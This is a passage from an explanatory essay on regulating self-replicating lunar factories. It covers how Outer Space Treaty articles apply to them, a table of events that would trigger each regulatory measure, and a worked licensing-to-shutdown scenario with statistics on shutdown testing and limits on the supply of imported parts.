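Article VI makes governments responsible for their companies in space and requires them to authorize and continually supervise what those companies do. Approving one seed and ignoring its descendants would probably not comply. Liability is less clear. The country that launches an object is liable for damage the object causes, but a factory built entirely from lunar soil was never launched. A court could treat the factory as an extension of the original seed, or decide that the rules don't cover it. Governments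 should settle this before licensing the first copy.

Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty protects the ownership of launched objects, including those "landed or constructed on a celestial body." The owner of a seed machine could cite this to claim its copies, although the article was almost certainly not written with self-replicating machines in mind. Owning a factory would not give anyone ownership of the ground beneath it.

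Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to consult others before starting an activity that they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference, but it doesn't give the other countries a veto. Consultations should consider the total number of factories planned, because many factories together may cause noticeable harm even if no single one would. NASA's team warned that small gas leaks from millions of factories could give the Moon enough atmosphere to disrupt equipment that depends on a vacuum.

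Article XII of the Treaty already lets countries visit one another's lunar installations on a reciprocal basis, after giving reasonable notice. A replicator agreement could add a right to inspect the machines' instructions and count their imported parts.

NASA's team expected some countries to object that an American factory was taking some of the "common heritage of all mankind." The 1979 Moon Agreement uses similar language and calls for an international system to govern mining. But no country that launches its own astronauts has joined it, so it offers little practical guidance.

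### When each measure should begin

Governments don't need to do all this now. They could agree which events would trigger each measure, and save the expensive ones until the machines have advanced further. The events must be observable, and should come early enough to leave time to prepare. Suppose a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, and a factory could do without imports five years after it first makes 90% of its own mass. Governments that started negotiating at 90% would finish five years late.

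| Event | What should begin |
|---|---|
| A machine assembles a working copy from purchased parts, unattended | A public register, incident reports and work on a legal definition |
| The copy makes another copy, also unattended | Tests of errors and stop signals over several generations, and treaty talks |
| A factory makes half its mass, including useful motors | Licences that limit the number of copies, with rules on ownership and liability |
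| A small plant makes control electronics with equipment that a factory could reproduce | International inspections and emergency exercises |
| A laboratory machine can live off ordinary outdoor material on Earth | Enforcement of a ban on release, with response equipment already in place |

A plan would need a strict definition of "unattended". NASA's team listed 20 steps for one robot to build another, from bolting the frame to the floor to starting the new computer. If a person corrected a misplaced part at step 12, the copying would count as attended. The Columbia robots wouldn't qualify as unattended, because an operator chose their movements.

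As the Foresight Institute argued, replication alone is a poor measure of risk, so the triggers should also record what people still supply to the machines. Companies might avoid a trigger by having a worker press an unnecessary button, so regulators need the power to judge whether the human help was needed. Secret projects could escape the system, which is a reason to protect employees who report them.

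### A lunar factory from proposal to shutdown

Suppose a company wants to land a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon and have it multiply into 64 factories. Each copy would need 4 tonnes of chips and precision parts from Earth. Each factory would take one working year to copy itself, or two calendar years because the basic NASA design has no power at night. Reaching 64 factories would take six doublings, or 12 years, and 252 tonnes of imports.

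The company's application would list every imported part, show where all 64 factories would stand, and name the owners. The company would also deposit money to dismantle the first factory, and add more before each copy. The government would consult other countries about the effects of all 64. It could then refuse the proposal or approve fewer factories.

The first full test would be in a sealed hall on Earth, with simulated lunar soil. The seed would have to make a copy, and the copy would have to make another. Engineers would then try to defeat the safeguards by altering the instructions, resetting clocks and imitating the transmitter. If a copy could store the complete instructions or run without a part from the crate, the company would have to change the design.

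On the Moon, the seed would at first make only products. Inspectors would watch how it behaved at sunset and whether it waited for permission to restart at dawn. The regulator would then approve one copy. The seed would have a six-cell counter, and each machine would make one copy per generation, so the counter would stop the population at 64 even if nobody sent a stop command.

The main shutdown test would come after three doublings, when there were eight factories. The operators would have three ways to stop the copying: switch off the instruction transmitter, withhold the crates, or cut the power. They should test each method on its own, because if they used all three at once and the copying stopped, they wouldn't know which ones had worked.

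One successful power cut at each of the eight factories wouldn't prove much. Engineers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 31%. They could repeat the test at every lunar dawn for two years, giving about 200 tests. If none failed and each test was independent, the limit would fall to about 1.5%. But repeated tests of the same machines aren't fully independent, because all eight might share a fault that appears only under unusual conditions.

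Limiting the supply of crates should therefore provide a second line of defence. If there were only two spare crates on the Moon, a factory that ignored both the power command and its counter, and had recorded the instructions, could still make at most two more copies. The licence should limit the stock, and other countries with lunar landers should agree not to deliver more. A large stockpile would be more convenient for the company, but it would also let a runaway population grow.

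The company would have to stop the programme if a factory failed the test, and the regulator should have its own means of cutting the power. Observers in lunar orbit could confirm that the factory was off by checking for heat. The deposit would pay for a mission to disable the factory if necessary.

Customers who depend on the factories could make a shutdown difficult even if the equipment worked. NASA's team asked whether people could really "unplug" all their computers, or the agency that pays American pensions. The factories should pass their first shutdown test before anyone relies on them for air, power or spare parts, and customers should keep enough in reserve to last through later tests. If the company built a plant to make its own chips, it should need a new licence, because restricting crates of chips would no longer limit how many copies could be made.
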